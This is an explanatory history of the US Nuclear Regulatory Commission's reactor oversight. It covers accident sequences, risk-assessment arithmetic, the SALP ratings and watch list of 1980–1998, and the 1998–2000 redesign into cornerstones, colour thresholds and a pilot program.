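# The Reactor Oversight Process: how the US nuclear regulator uses performance indicators to decide where to inspect

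## Reactor risk, licensees and inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear reactors. Utilities and other power companies run the plants, and a company that holds an operating license is called a licensee. Since April 2000 the NRC has overseen operating reactors through the Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC based the program's structure on how reactor accidents happen, and many of its thresholds on estimates of how likely those accidents are.

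### How an accident unfolds

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in fuel pellets, which are sealed inside long metal rods. Water flowing past the rods carries the heat off to make steam for a turbine. Splitting the atoms leaves highly radioactive products in the fuel. Three barriers separate these products from the public: the sealed rods, the heavy steel reactor vessel with its piping, and a reinforced concrete containment structure around the reactor.

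When something goes wrong, automatic systems or the operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, which is called a scram. Fuel that loses its cooling water after a scram will still overheat, because the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat for days and weeks. Much of a plant's safety equipment exists to keep water on the fuel during this time.

The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), which records the reasoning behind the oversight program, describes a serious accident as a sequence of events. An initiating event, such as a turbine trip, a loss of feedwater, or a loss of the connection to the electric grid, first disrupts the plant's steady operation. Then one or more mitigating systems fail. These are the safety systems built to cope with such disruptions, including pumps that inject water, equipment that removes leftover heat, and emergency generators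 that power both. Finally, several of the barriers fail. The plant and the local authorities then follow the emergency plan to try to keep people away from the release.

The amount of radioactive material released in an accident depends heavily on where the chain of events stops. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after the water level first dropped below the top of the fuel. The containment held, however, and the plant released only about 0.55 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of questions and answers published by the NRC, puts the iodine-131 release at 130,000 terabecquerels for Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 and 1.2 million for Chernobyl in 1986.

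Each operating license includes technical specifications, which are legally binding limits on how the licensee may run the reactor. They cover, among other things, which safety equipment must be in working order and how long it may be out of service. If an emergency generator fails a test, the licensee normally has to shut down the reactor unless it repairs the generator within a fixed time.

### Putting a number on the risk

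Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often such a chain might occur in full. Analysts list the initiating events and draw an event tree for each one, a diagram that branches at every safety system the plant would need, with one branch for success and one for failure. They also draw a fault tree for each system, which breaks its failure down into failures of pumps, valves, circuit breakers and people. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that analysts then multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures that follow, and add up all the sequences that lead to the same outcome.

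Core damage is the most important outcome here. Siu and colleagues define it as fuel damage so extensive that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped to the environment. This definition applies whether or not the containment holds, so the Three Mile Island accident counts as core damage. Core damage frequency is the estimated chance of core damage per reactor-year, which is one year of operation of one reactor.

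Probabilistic risk assessment gained acceptance by revealing risks that engineers had underrated. The first comprehensive assessment, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, found that a small pipe break could contribute more to risk than the large break that designers had prepared for. It also drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several redundant machines at once.

Loss of grid power is a simple example. A plant's pumps normally run on outside electricity. If that supply fails, the reactor scrams and emergency generators, usually diesels, have to start and keep running. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events*, estimated from 2009 to 2023 data that a running US reactor loses outside power 0.0236 times a year on average, or about once in 42 years. For plants that need one of two emergency generators to work, Ma (2025), in *System Study*,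 estimated a 0.0030 chance that the emergency power system fails when it has to run for 24 hours. Multiplying the two numbers gives the rate at which such a reactor would lose both outside and emergency power, which engineers call a station blackout. It is about seven times in 100,000 years.

A blackout is not yet core damage. Many plants have a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, and crews may restore power before the fuel overheats. Suppose, purely for the sake of the arithmetic, that these last defenses fail one time in twenty. The sequence then contributes

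0.0236 per year × 0.0030 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

to the plant's core damage frequency, or about three and a half chances in a million each year. A full assessment adds up a large number of such sequences, including ones that begin with fires, floods and earthquakes. The example also shows what redundancy buys. Where any one of four or more generators is enough, Ma puts the chance of failure at about 0.00045, and the same sequence contributes only about half a chance in a million.

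Multiplying these probabilities works only if whatever cut off the grid did not also damage the generators, or if the probability of generator failure already allows for that. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators. Analysts therefore model shared causes of failure separately, and how well they do so greatly affects the result.

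For oversight, the NRC often cares less about the total core damage frequency than about a change in it. This difference, written ΔCDF, is the frequency after some change minus the frequency before. In the example, suppose poor maintenance raises the chance of losing emergency power from 0.0030 to 0.0038, or eight more failures in every 10,000 demands. The sequence's contribution then rises by about one in a million per year.

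An increase in core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year is small by most standards, and NRC guidance uses this value to mark when a change counts as small. If all 93 reactors in Ma's study carried such an increase permanently, the country could expect one additional core damage accident in about 11,000 years. Siu and colleagues collected licensees' own estimates of total core damage frequency, which ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median near 5 × 10⁻⁵. An increase of 10⁻⁶ would add 2 percent to the risk of the median plant and 25 percent to the risk of the plant with the lowest estimate.

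All of these figures are imprecise. In the older studies that quantified their uncertainty, the upper end of the range for core damage frequency was typically about ten or more times the lower end. Those ranges didn't account for errors in the structure of the models, sabotage or the effects of aging. ΔCDF is somewhat more reliable than the totals because the "before" and "after" figures come from the same model, so many of its errors cancel.

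### Who does what

The licensee operates the plant and is primarily responsible for its safety. The NRC sets requirements, licenses plants and their control room operators, and inspects. Each licensee keeps a corrective action program, in which it records problems, judges how much they matter for safety, sets priorities and tracks each problem until it is fixed. Entries can be as minor as a leaking valve.

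The NRC relies heavily on each licensee's program for finding and fixing problems. When inspectors find a violation of very low safety significance, they normally describe it in a report and leave the licensee to correct it through this program, according to the NRC's public brochure *Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC may issue a formal notice of violation if the licensee does not enter the problem in its program or does not correct it within a reasonable time. This arrangement saves both sides effort, but it depends on the quality of the licensee's program. The NRC says ineffective programs were common at troubled plants in the past, so its inspectors also examine the programs themselves.

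Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work full time at a plant, with at least two at each site. They monitor daily operations and carry out a large part of the baseline inspection, the minimum program that every plant receives regardless of performance. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* calls them the agency's "essential eyes and ears", and the Commission kept them in place when it decided in March 2026 to shrink the baseline program.

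Resident inspectors are generalists, so specialists travel from one of four regional offices, in Pennsylvania, Georgia, Illinois and Texas, to inspect areas such as fire protection, radiation safety, emergency planning, cyber security and electrical design. The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* describes how the work has been divided since a reorganization in 2026. In each region, one division manages the resident inspectors through branches that each cover a handful of sites, and another runs the specialist inspections and examines applicants for operator licenses. The heads of the four regions now report to a single chief inspector's office, but the regions still make routine decisions about overseeing particular plants.

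The Commission heads the agency and has up to five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Here "the Commission" means these commissioners and "the staff" means the agency's employees. The staff inspect and assess individual plants and propose changes to the oversight program. The Commission votes on the larger changes and gives the staff written direction. On March 28, 2000, five days before the program began, it approved using the Reactor Oversight Process at all plants. Commissioners also hold a public meeting each year on the plants that need the closest attention.

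### Judging safety without accidents

Unlike a road traffic regulator, which can count crashes, the NRC has almost no serious accidents to count. Siu and colleagues give the US record for light-water reactors, the type in commercial use, as one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From that single event they derive a core damage frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with an eightyfold range from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴.

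After Fukushima, critics pointed out that estimates based on counting accidents were well above those from the risk models, and concluded that the models were unrealistic. Siu and colleagues reply that counting ignores the differences between plants and the improvements since 1979. Their objection is fair, but the record is also too short to show that the models are right. If every US reactor had always run at the present median of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one core damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years would have been about 17 percent. The one accident that occurred is compatible with that median, but also with a risk several times higher.

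Counting core damage accidents cannot show whether a single plant has become less safe. If a reactor with median risk deteriorated until core damage was ten times as likely, it would still have about a 97 percent chance of running for sixty years without such an accident. Until one happened, its accident record would look the same as a well-run plant's, so anyone relying on that record would learn of the decline only when the accident occurred.

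The staff therefore look further back along the accident chain, at events common enough to count. Johnson and Ma had data on 43 losses of outside power at individual reactors over fifteen years. Scrams, failures of safety equipment, radioactivity in the cooling water and mistakes in emergency drills give further evidence. In 2024, one of the two reactors at the South Texas plant lost its outside power and scrammed automatically. This was an initiating event, the first link in the chain, and the chain went no further. The NRC lists such events and, for many of them, estimates how likely core damage was in the circumstances. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long followed the agency, notes that only one of the equipment problems and near misses at US plants over four decades led to core damage.

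Reasoning from small events to large ones assumes that a declining plant will have small problems first, early enough for someone to act. The NRC openly acknowledges making this assumption. When its staff designed the program, they assumed that if employees at a plant were afraid to raise safety concerns, problems would keep occurring until a performance indicator crossed its threshold or an inspector found them. Risk models can rank small events by importance, but using them does not guarantee that the warning will come in time.

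The NRC uses the Reactor Oversight Process to make this judgment about every operating plant each quarter. According to its *ROP Framework*, licensees report a fixed set of performance indicators and NRC inspectors add their findings. The staff give each indicator and finding a color, from green to red, within seven areas of safety and security called cornerstones. The NRC then uses a published table to convert the colors into a level of response, from the baseline inspection alone to suspension of the plant's license.

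## Plant ratings and the watch list, 1980 to 1998

Before the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC had no fixed rule for deciding when a plant needed closer attention. Its managers judged each plant on what inspectors and licensees had reported. From 1980 they rated every plant periodically, and from 1986 the most senior managers also met twice a year to draw up a "watch list" of the plants that worried them most.

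### Report cards after Three Mile Island

The NRC was grading reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Twice a year it gave each one an A, B or C, and even a C meant acceptable performance. Three Mile Island had B's, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. One recommendation after the accident was that every licensee should regularly undergo an intensive and open review of its performance. The NRC created the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) to carry this out.

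SALP divided a plant's work into seven functional areas, which the NRC later cut to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support (which included radiation protection). Every 12 to 24 months, a board of three NRC managers, two from the regional office and one from headquarters, reviewed each area. A score of 1 meant high performance, 2 satisfactory and 3 acceptable, so the new scale had no failing grade either. The board used inspection reports, enforcement actions, performance data, the licensee's own assessments and reviews by outside bodies. It also visited the site and talked with plant managers. The board sent its recommendations to the NRC's regional administrator, and regional managers used the results to plan inspections.

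The ratings were meant to assess each plant as a whole, but their broad categories and long review periods made the scores easy to dispute. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, argued that raters could pick a few examples from two years of records to support whatever they already believed about a plant. The owner could then object that older examples no longer applied. The NRC later added a shorter review every six months, based on a running list of issues at each plant.

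### The senior management meetings

In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater, the water supplied to the steam generators that remove heat from the reactor. The following year, the NRC's executive director for operations, who leads the staff, acknowledged that the agency had not always promptly recognized the signs of a declining plant. To correct this, the agency held senior management meetings about every six months, where the executive director met with the regional administrators and the directors of the headquarters offices. Managers held screening meetings beforehand to review the data on every reactor and choose which ones to discuss.

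The participants received a notebook with inspection results, enforcement history, SALP scores, risk information and a new set of performance indicators for each of these plants. *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how an NRC task group developed the indicators. The group considered 17 measures in a trial at 50 reactors. The final set of eight included automatic scrams, safety system failures, forced outages and the radiation dose to workers. The group had also selected a measure of the maintenance backlog, but the NRC dropped it after the industry objected. Licensees supplied most of the data, and NRC officials told GAO that nobody had made a concerted effort to check it.

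The managers could leave a plant alone, send its owner a "trending letter" warning of a decline, or put it on the watch list. *Summary of the NRC Senior Management Meeting* (McCree, 1997) describes the list's categories. A Category 2 plant could keep running under close monitoring. A Category 3 plant was already shut down and needed the NRC's authorization to restart. Category 1 was for plants that had just come off the list. Over eleven years the NRC listed 41 reactors, or 37 percent of the country's total. In 1997 the list had 14 reactors, the most since 1988.

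The NRC never defined precisely what would put a plant on the list. Much depended on the regional administrator, who presented the evidence on the region's plants. According to the NRC's basis document for the current program, regional administrators could veto the group's decisions, sometimes with results that did not fit the plant's data, and the treatment of plants varied widely between regions. Managers tried to reduce these differences by visiting one another's regions.

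According to the basis document, the owner of a listed plant usually had to meet with the Commission and shut the plant for one to two years to fix its problems, which might cost $250 million to $500 million. The NRC estimated that a shutdown cost $249,000 to $310,000 a day in operating costs and replacement power, or $91 million to $226 million over one to two years. Repairs would have to explain much of the rest of the cost. Investors also reacted badly to listings.

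In fiscal year 1996, the NRC fined 28 plants a total of $3.7 million, about as much as one plant lost in two weeks of shutdown. The watch list was therefore one of the strongest forms of pressure the agency had, although some plants ran for years while on the list and others shut down long before the NRC listed them.

### Dresden

Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant in Illinois, which had two operating reactors, was one of the plants that kept running. The NRC listed it in June 1987, removed it in December 1988 and listed it again in January 1992. The reasons for the second listing included poor procedures, weak supervision of work and the condition of the equipment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Dresden was on the list for nearly eight of SALP's last ten years.

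In June 1996 the senior managers decided to send an independent team to the plant. The team found that safety performance had improved, but slowly and unevenly. Control room operators were doing well, and the equipment was in better condition. But engineers had lost track of the design basis (the functions and limits that equipment must meet) for a system that cools the containment. Weak testing had also let degraded equipment go undetected, and the maintenance backlog was large.

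The managers discussed these results in January 1997, using a checklist for removing plants from the watch list. Of the 26 entries on Dresden's checklist, the staff marked ten "yes" and twelve "no" and left four mixed or undecided. Dresden had a working training simulator, a probabilistic risk assessment and a reorganized management, but it lacked an effective program for finding the root causes of problems and long-term funding for most of its repairs. The checklist had no weights or passing score, so the managers still had to use their judgment, and they kept Dresden on the list.

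At the same meeting the managers added two more Commonwealth Edison plants, Zion and LaSalle, to the watch list. Zion had been on the list from January 1991 to January 1993 and had stopped improving soon after it came off. LaSalle had received a trending letter in 1994, and a year later the NRC had told the company that its remedies were working. Then in June 1996 a large amount of foam sealant got into a tunnel carrying cooling water for safety equipment. The managers observed that Commonwealth Edison tended to concentrate on whichever plants the NRC was watching most closely, and thought this might explain why its plants improved and declined in cycles. If so, the company improved its listed plants partly by diverting attention from its others. They recommended asking the company's chief executive for information to show whether it could run six nuclear stations at once with more than marginal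 safety performance.

### Trouble that the NRC knew about

Senators Joseph Lieberman and Joseph Biden requested GAO's 1997 audit because they were concerned that some plants had declined seriously under the NRC's oversight. GAO examined three of them: Salem in New Jersey, Millstone in Connecticut and Cooper in Nebraska. The NRC had known about serious problems at all three for years.

Senior NRC managers first discussed Salem in January 1990, when staff reported weak management, ineffective repairs and an increase in personnel errors. The owner replaced managers and issued a series of improvement plans. It shut down both reactors in May and June 1995 after safety equipment failed, and then identified about 31,000 items of work to finish before restarting. The NRC drew up its own list of 43 technical issues, 38 of which it had known about while the plant was running. It put Salem on the watch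 list only in January 1997, when the plant was already improving. The senior NRC managers admitted that they should have acted much earlier, and said the efforts of Salem's new management team had influenced their previous decisions.

At Millstone, the managers had noted a decline by June 1991 and discussed the plant at nearly every later meeting. In 1993 workers tried about 30 times over more than two months to repair a leaking valve while the Unit 2 reactor kept running. The senior resident inspector recommended a shutdown, but regional managers disagreed because they saw no regulatory basis for ordering one. The repair attempts eventually damaged the valve so badly that the reactor had to shut down anyway, and the NRC fined the owner $237,500. The NRC did not put the plant on the watch list until January 1996. Two months later *Time* magazine ran a cover story about Millstone employees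 who had reported safety problems.

The NRC then discovered that Millstone had operated outside its approved design for many years. This undermined a basic assumption of the agency's oversight, that a plant was safe if it matched its design and followed the rules, since the design included backup systems in case equipment failed. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, said it had stopped inspecting plants against their design basis too early. The agency began requiring every licensee to certify that its plant matched the approved design.

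Cooper never went on the watch list, but it received three trending letters in a row. Its owner shut it down in 1994 after safety systems failed. In a test that May, neither of its emergency generators worked as required. The NRC found that some of the violations dated back to the plant's start-up in 1974. Officials had assumed through the 1970s and 1980s that Cooper was an above-average plant, so they had rarely ordered special inspections to look for hidden problems.

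GAO concluded that the NRC had a "culture of tolerating problems", which it attributed partly to confidence in backup systems and partly to reliance on licensees' promises. The NRC accepted that safety margins had fallen at the three plants but maintained that the problems had never been serious enough to justify shutting the plants down. GAO had chosen these plants because they were among the worst cases, so its findings do not show how often the NRC acted too late. At these plants, the NRC already had plenty of information and kept waiting, so more information alone would not have been enough to make it act sooner. GAO repeated its criticisms to Congress in July 1998, in testimony published as *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998).

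### Trouble that the NRC missed

The NRC had considered Maine Yankee a good plant. In December 1995, however, the agency received allegations that the licensee had knowingly misrepresented problems with a computer code it used to analyze small leaks of cooling water. The NRC limited the reactor's power the next month and later sent an independent assessment team.

The team found that equipment had deteriorated and safety margins had shrunk. It blamed pressure to produce cheap electricity and a staff that did not question enough. Employees reported only fairly serious problems, so management never learned of many others. In December 1996 the licensee shut the plant down after finding deficiencies in how it had separated safety cables and tested control circuits. The senior managers first discussed Maine Yankee the following month and immediately put it on the watch list.

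The performance indicators had given no warning. McCree reports that they showed "generally average" safety performance at the plant. They had also given no warning at most of the plants that caused concern at that meeting. The managers added five sites to the list, and the indicators pointed to a problem at only one, Zion. They showed nothing notable at Crystal River or LaSalle, and Salem had been idle too long for its figures to mean much. The managers also recommended trending letters for Clinton and Point Beach, where the indicators were good.

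### Criticism from both sides

The nuclear industry thought the NRC intervened too much, and unpredictably, which was nearly the opposite of GAO's complaint. In 1994 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, commissioned the consulting firm Towers Perrin to study the agency. The firm's report raised more than 600 specific issues. In *Near Death*, the NRC's historian, Wellock, singles out the report's criticism that SALP's assessments were "subjective".

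In the NRC's *Briefing by Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) on Their Nuclear Regulatory Review Study* (1994), Phillip Bayne, NEI's president, told the Commission that the industry had few objections to the formal rules. He complained that the NRC applied them inconsistently and lacked clear criteria for compliance, which let individual officials press licensees to do more than the rules required. Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, had opened the meeting by responding to the study. He said that a licensee had a duty to object when it had sound safety reasons, and that taking an unsafe action because of perceived pressure from the NRC would be an "unconscionable dereliction".

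The report is evidence of how licensees saw the agency, as Bayne himself said, and licensees had an obvious interest in lighter regulation. But they and GAO both complained that they could not tell what level of performance would lead the NRC to act.

In June 1996 the Commission ordered a review of the senior management meetings, and the staff hired the consulting firm Arthur Andersen to do it. The consultants studied the written record of the meetings from 1992 to 1996, built a database of 1,700 entries on the reasons given for decisions, and held more than 30 interviews with NRC staff and utility executives. They also combined nine existing measures into a trend chart for each of 109 reactors.

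The NRC's *Briefing on Analysis of Quantifying Plant Watch List Indicators* (1997) reports that the agency had often been slow to list plants and had treated plants with similar records differently, though no one interviewed named a listed plant that did not belong on the list. NRC managers tended to wait for an event and then look back for its causes. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan noted that one plant had looked bad on the charts for a decade without being listed, because it never had an event. The managers also gave great weight to new leaders and improvement plans before anyone could know their effects. Few, if any, named the performance indicators as a main basis for their decisions.

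*Staff Action Plan to Improve the Senior Management Meeting Process* (Callan, 1997) also reports that regional administrators dominated the meetings, that there were no clear criteria for the different levels of action, and that a mass of unsorted information overwhelmed the participants. The consultants had also found ten plants that were not on the watch list but had indicators similar to those of plants that were. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the trend charts were only a demonstration and the consultants did not intend the NRC to judge operating reactors by them.

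### How well the ratings matched the plants

During the trial of the indicators, the NRC found that plants with better indicators generally had better SALP scores. A later NRC review found that plants on the watch list generally had worse indicators than plants the NRC considered good, and that in many cases the indicators had worsened significantly one to two years before the plant was listed.

These results support the indicators less than they seem to. The boards that set SALP scores and the managers who drew up the watch list could both see the indicators, so some agreement was to be expected. Since the NRC often listed plants years late, an indicator could worsen well before a plant was listed but still after the plant's performance had declined. Richard Barrett, who presented the Arthur Andersen study to the Commission, said there was "no base truth" that would show which plants should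 have been on the list.

The record of individual plants suggests that SALP scores were slow to change. Inspectors said Salem's equipment was in poor condition in 1989, but the plant's scores did not fall until 1993. Point Beach received a good assessment in April 1996, and within nine months the senior managers wanted to send it a warning. They took the contrast as a sign that the NRC had intervened early, but they also said that some of the plant's problems were longstanding and had only just come to light, so the good assessment had missed them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, more than three dozen reactors had shutdowns of over a year during the SALP era to correct safety problems. These shutdowns show that problems had accumulated, but also that the NRC would keep a plant closed until its owner fixed them.

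Indicators alone would not have done better in every case. According to Barrett, at least two of the plants on the NRC's watch list had problems that nobody could have identified from indicators. At Clinton, inspectors saw operators break procedures to keep the reactor running while the plant's indicators still looked good. Judgment let the senior managers act on this kind of evidence. Callan defended the use of judgment, arguing that the managers should sometimes disagree with a SALP board because they brought in knowledge from across the agency.

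Judgment also allowed the NRC to consider the quality of a plant's management, which both the agency and the industry regarded as critical to safety. The NRC's senior managers discussed it regularly but had little systematic evidence, because the agency had removed management assessment from its inspection guidance in the early 1990s and inspection reports avoided the subject. Edward Jordan, a senior NRC official, told the Commission that the industry had objected when the agency tried to judge managers' abilities directly. The staff therefore inferred the quality of management largely from past problems. GAO wanted the NRC to make management assessment a mandatory part of inspection. The agency broadly agreed with GAO's recommendations but said that management was difficult to assess.

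Arthur Andersen proposed a compromise between indicators and judgment. If a plant's indicators crossed set limits, the NRC would presume that the plant belonged on the watch list, and the managers would have to give reasons for leaving it off. The staff accepted the idea in April 1997 and planned to try new indicators at the June 1998 meeting. But by then, both the staff and the industry were working on replacements for the whole system.

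## The redesign of oversight, 1998 to 2000

By the summer of 1998 the NRC had two competing designs for a new oversight system. Its staff wanted to turn inspectors' findings into scores, while the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) wanted to judge plants mainly by measured results such as reactor shutdowns and equipment failures. The process the Commission approved in 2000 combined parts of both.

### Two designs

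A team from headquarters and the four regions began work on the staff's design in September 1997. *Status of the Integrated Review of the NRC Assessment Process* (Callan, 1998) presented it to the Commission the following March. Each plant would have a list of every weakness that appeared in an inspection report or a licensee's event report, and inspectors and regional managers would give each weakness points. A problem that could lead to a violation if uncorrected might get one point, and more points would go to a problem that had already affected the plant or broken a rule.

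The staff would sort the entries into categories such as human performance, engineering and the condition of equipment. They would then add up each category's points over 12 months and compare the total with set thresholds to rate the category Green, Yellow or Red. A published decision model would list the actions for the NRC to consider. Good performance would earn no credit. The team assumed that if inspectors sampled every area and found nothing wrong, the plant met the requirements. Callan acknowledged that scoring would still involve judgment, but argued that this was best left to the people closest to the evidence.

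The commissioners disagreed about whether to publish this plan for comment. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) shows that Greta Dicus voted against publication and Nils Diaz voted partly against it. The Commission went ahead with publication, but on conditions that its secretary sent to the staff on June 30 in *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998). The Commission did not want enforcement to be a "driving force" of the assessments, and it opposed color-coded ratings and a process based mainly on scoring.

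The Commission also asked how the staff would treat plants fairly when some received more inspection than others. This was a serious weakness of the scoring plan, because a plant with more inspectors would tend to collect more points even if it was no worse. The Commission wanted to know, too, why low-level violations had doubled in two years while the industry's performance indicators were improving. A score based largely on violations could have shown the industry getting worse over the same period.

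NEI started its design from the release of radioactive material and worked backward to what would have to go wrong first. The design measured how well a plant maintained its barriers against a release, avoided events that could challenge them, and kept its safety systems working. Thresholds would divide each indicator into three bands. In the top band the licensee would deal with problems itself, in the middle band the NRC would step in, and performance in the bottom band would be unacceptable.

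This design depended less on where inspectors chose to look, but it could miss faults that had not yet caused trouble. One member of the public warned the NRC that equipment reliability figures did not accurately reflect longstanding design problems. Maine Yankee had been an example.

The NRC was also under political pressure. According to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*, an industry press release, NEI's Colvin told a Senate subcommittee that "immediate, fundamental changes in policy and culture are necessary". A commissioner later described that summer as the agency's "near death" budget experience (NRC, 1999). The staff gave up refining their own plan and set out to write a single set of recommendations, citing NEI's proposal, the Commission's objections and the Senate hearing among their reasons.

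### The autumn workshop

In September 1998 the Commission suspended the SALP ratings, which freed regional managers and inspectors to work on the redesign. The staff then held a four-day public workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, starting on September 28. More than 300 people attended, including licensees, state and foreign regulators, Senate staff, GAO and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Frank Gillespie, one of the staff's managers, described the results in the NRC's *Briefing on Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1998). The participants had reached consensus on the overall framework and the aim of each part, and roughly 80 percent agreement on the principles for running it, including the basic assumption that indicators and thresholds could work. They had not settled how to integrate the different kinds of data or what kind of reporting program licensees should follow. They had also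 spent more time on the threshold at which the NRC would start to step in than on the one at which a plant would have to shut down.

The NRC also received 26 written comments. No respondent wanted the agency to keep formally recognizing superior plants, and most opposed keeping the watch list. Most also supported performance indicators, but 19 of the 26 responses came from the industry and its contractors and lawyers, so this is weak evidence of public opinion.

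### Seven cornerstones

The staff sent its recommendations to the Commission on January 8, 1999, in SECY-99-007, *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Travers, 1999). Travers had succeeded Callan as executive director for operations. The paper started from the NRC's mission of protecting public health and safety, which the staff divided into three strategic areas and then into seven cornerstones. If a licensee met the objectives of all seven, the NRC would have reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

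| Strategic area | Cornerstone | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | Limit how often something upsets the plant's steady operation |
| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Keep the systems that respond to such events available, reliable and capable |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Keep the fuel rods, reactor cooling system and containment intact |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Ensure that the licensee can carry out its emergency plan |
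| Radiation safety | Public | Protect the public from radioactive releases in routine operation |
| Radiation safety | Occupational | Protect workers from radiation |
| Safeguards | Physical protection | Protect the plant against sabotage |

The four reactor safety cornerstones follow the order in which an accident would unfold. The emergency preparedness cornerstone covers only the licensee's part of the emergency response, because another federal agency oversees the off-site part.

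For each cornerstone, the staff listed what they needed to know and looked for an indicator that would measure it. Where they found none, they assigned inspectors to the subject. Where an indicator covered only part of a subject, inspectors would cover the rest, and where it was sufficient, they would only check that the licensee's numbers were right. Inspectors would also review how well each licensee found and fixed its own problems. These tasks made up the new baseline inspection.

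The indicators replaced less inspection than one might expect from this rule. The staff listed 21 subjects to inspect under mitigating systems, and 15 of them, including fire protection, flood protection and the design of safety systems, had no indicator. Emergency preparedness was easier to measure, and in three of its six subjects inspectors only had to verify the data.

The staff assumed that poor human performance, a weak corrective action program, and employees' fear of raising safety concerns would show up in the seven cornerstones, so they gave none of these its own cornerstone. They also expected a few significant events to occur with little or no earlier sign of decline.

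### What the colors mean

In June 1998 the Commission told the staff not to color-code its ratings. Six months later the staff proposed colors again, this time with four levels that extended NEI's bands. The colors applied to both indicators and inspection findings, and the staff linked them to the change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF).

| Color | Meaning | ΔCDF per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The plant fully meets the cornerstone's objectives, and risk is normal | No figure given |
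| White | The plant meets the objectives with a minimal loss of safety margin | Up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Yellow | The plant meets the objectives with a significant loss of safety margin | Up to 10⁻⁴ |
| Red | Performance is unacceptable, and the NRC would not normally let the plant operate | Above 10⁻⁴ |

For a plant with the median core damage frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a lasting change at the top of the White range would raise that frequency by 20 percent, and one at the top of the Yellow range would triple it. The staff set limits ten times lower for increases in the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material. Travers wrote that even at Red, some margin would remain before the public faced undue risk.

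One defining principle was that an indicator and an inspection finding that crossed the same threshold would be equally significant for safety and call for a similar response. The NRC could therefore combine scrams, faulty pumps and missed emergency drills in a single table, the Action Matrix, to decide how closely to watch a plant.

But the staff could base only some of the thresholds on risk models. For security equipment, for example, they relied on the professional judgment of NRC staff and industry representatives. The NRC decided that a White in security should have the same consequences as a White for scrams, although nobody had shown that the two carried the same risk. NEI later complained that some results in emergency preparedness and security were inconsistent with those in the other cornerstones.

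Other principles dealt with fines. The size of a fine would not affect a plant's assessment, but the problem behind it would. In March, Travers (1999) went further in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)*, proposing that the NRC normally stop fining licensees for violations it graded by color and rely on the prospect of closer oversight to make them improve. The NRC would keep fines mainly for violations that caused actual harm, were willful or interfered with its oversight.

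### The Commission's conditions

All five commissioners approved SECY-99-007, but the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) includes several objections to the thresholds. An indicator for scrams would turn Red only above 25 scrams in 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or about one every twelve days. Dicus pointed out that the staff thought no plant could reach that number in practice. Many other indicators had no Red threshold, which seemed to imply that any performance in those areas, however bad, would be acceptable. Jeffrey Merrifield asked how the staff would keep the annual review of the worst plants from turning into another watch list.

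The staff revised the table of indicators and the Action Matrix and submitted the follow-up paper. Four commissioners approved it and Dicus approved it in part, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). On June 18 the Commission's new secretary, Vietti-Cook, sent the staff the Commission's decision in *Staff Requirements* (1999). The Commission approved the concepts and a pilot program but moved the start of the full program from January to April 2000 to leave more time to learn from the pilot.

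The Commission also rejected one of the staff's criteria for a successful pilot, a 15 percent cut in resources compared with the old core inspection program. The staff had promised to let risk determine how much inspection plants needed, and the Commission thought a target fixed in advance contradicted that promise. The Commission warned that licensees might search less hard for their own problems if the NRC graded whatever they found.

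Commenters had asked how the process would deal with a plant that crossed no thresholds but had many minor faults, which might precede a serious one. Travers had acknowledged in January that the NRC would treat findings of low significance as such, however many there were. NRC researchers were studying whether they could calculate the combined risk of such problems, but the Commission told the staff to end that project. It asked them instead to ensure that the process could deal with the breakdown of a whole program, such as a licensee's corrective action program. This avoided a return to adding up minor violations, which critics had disliked in the old system, but left the staff without a method for judging when many small faults amounted to a large one.

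### The pilot

The pilot ran from May 30 to November 27, 1999, at two sites in each region, with 13 reactors in all. The sites included Salem and Cooper, two of the plants in GAO's 1997 audit.

Travers (2000), in *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program*, reported that the licensees submitted all their indicators within the 14 days allowed, but some contained errors. Most errors were minor and came from old data or unclear definitions, but some plants had substantial errors that continued for some time. Accuracy had improved significantly by the end of the pilot, after many changes to the industry's reporting guide.

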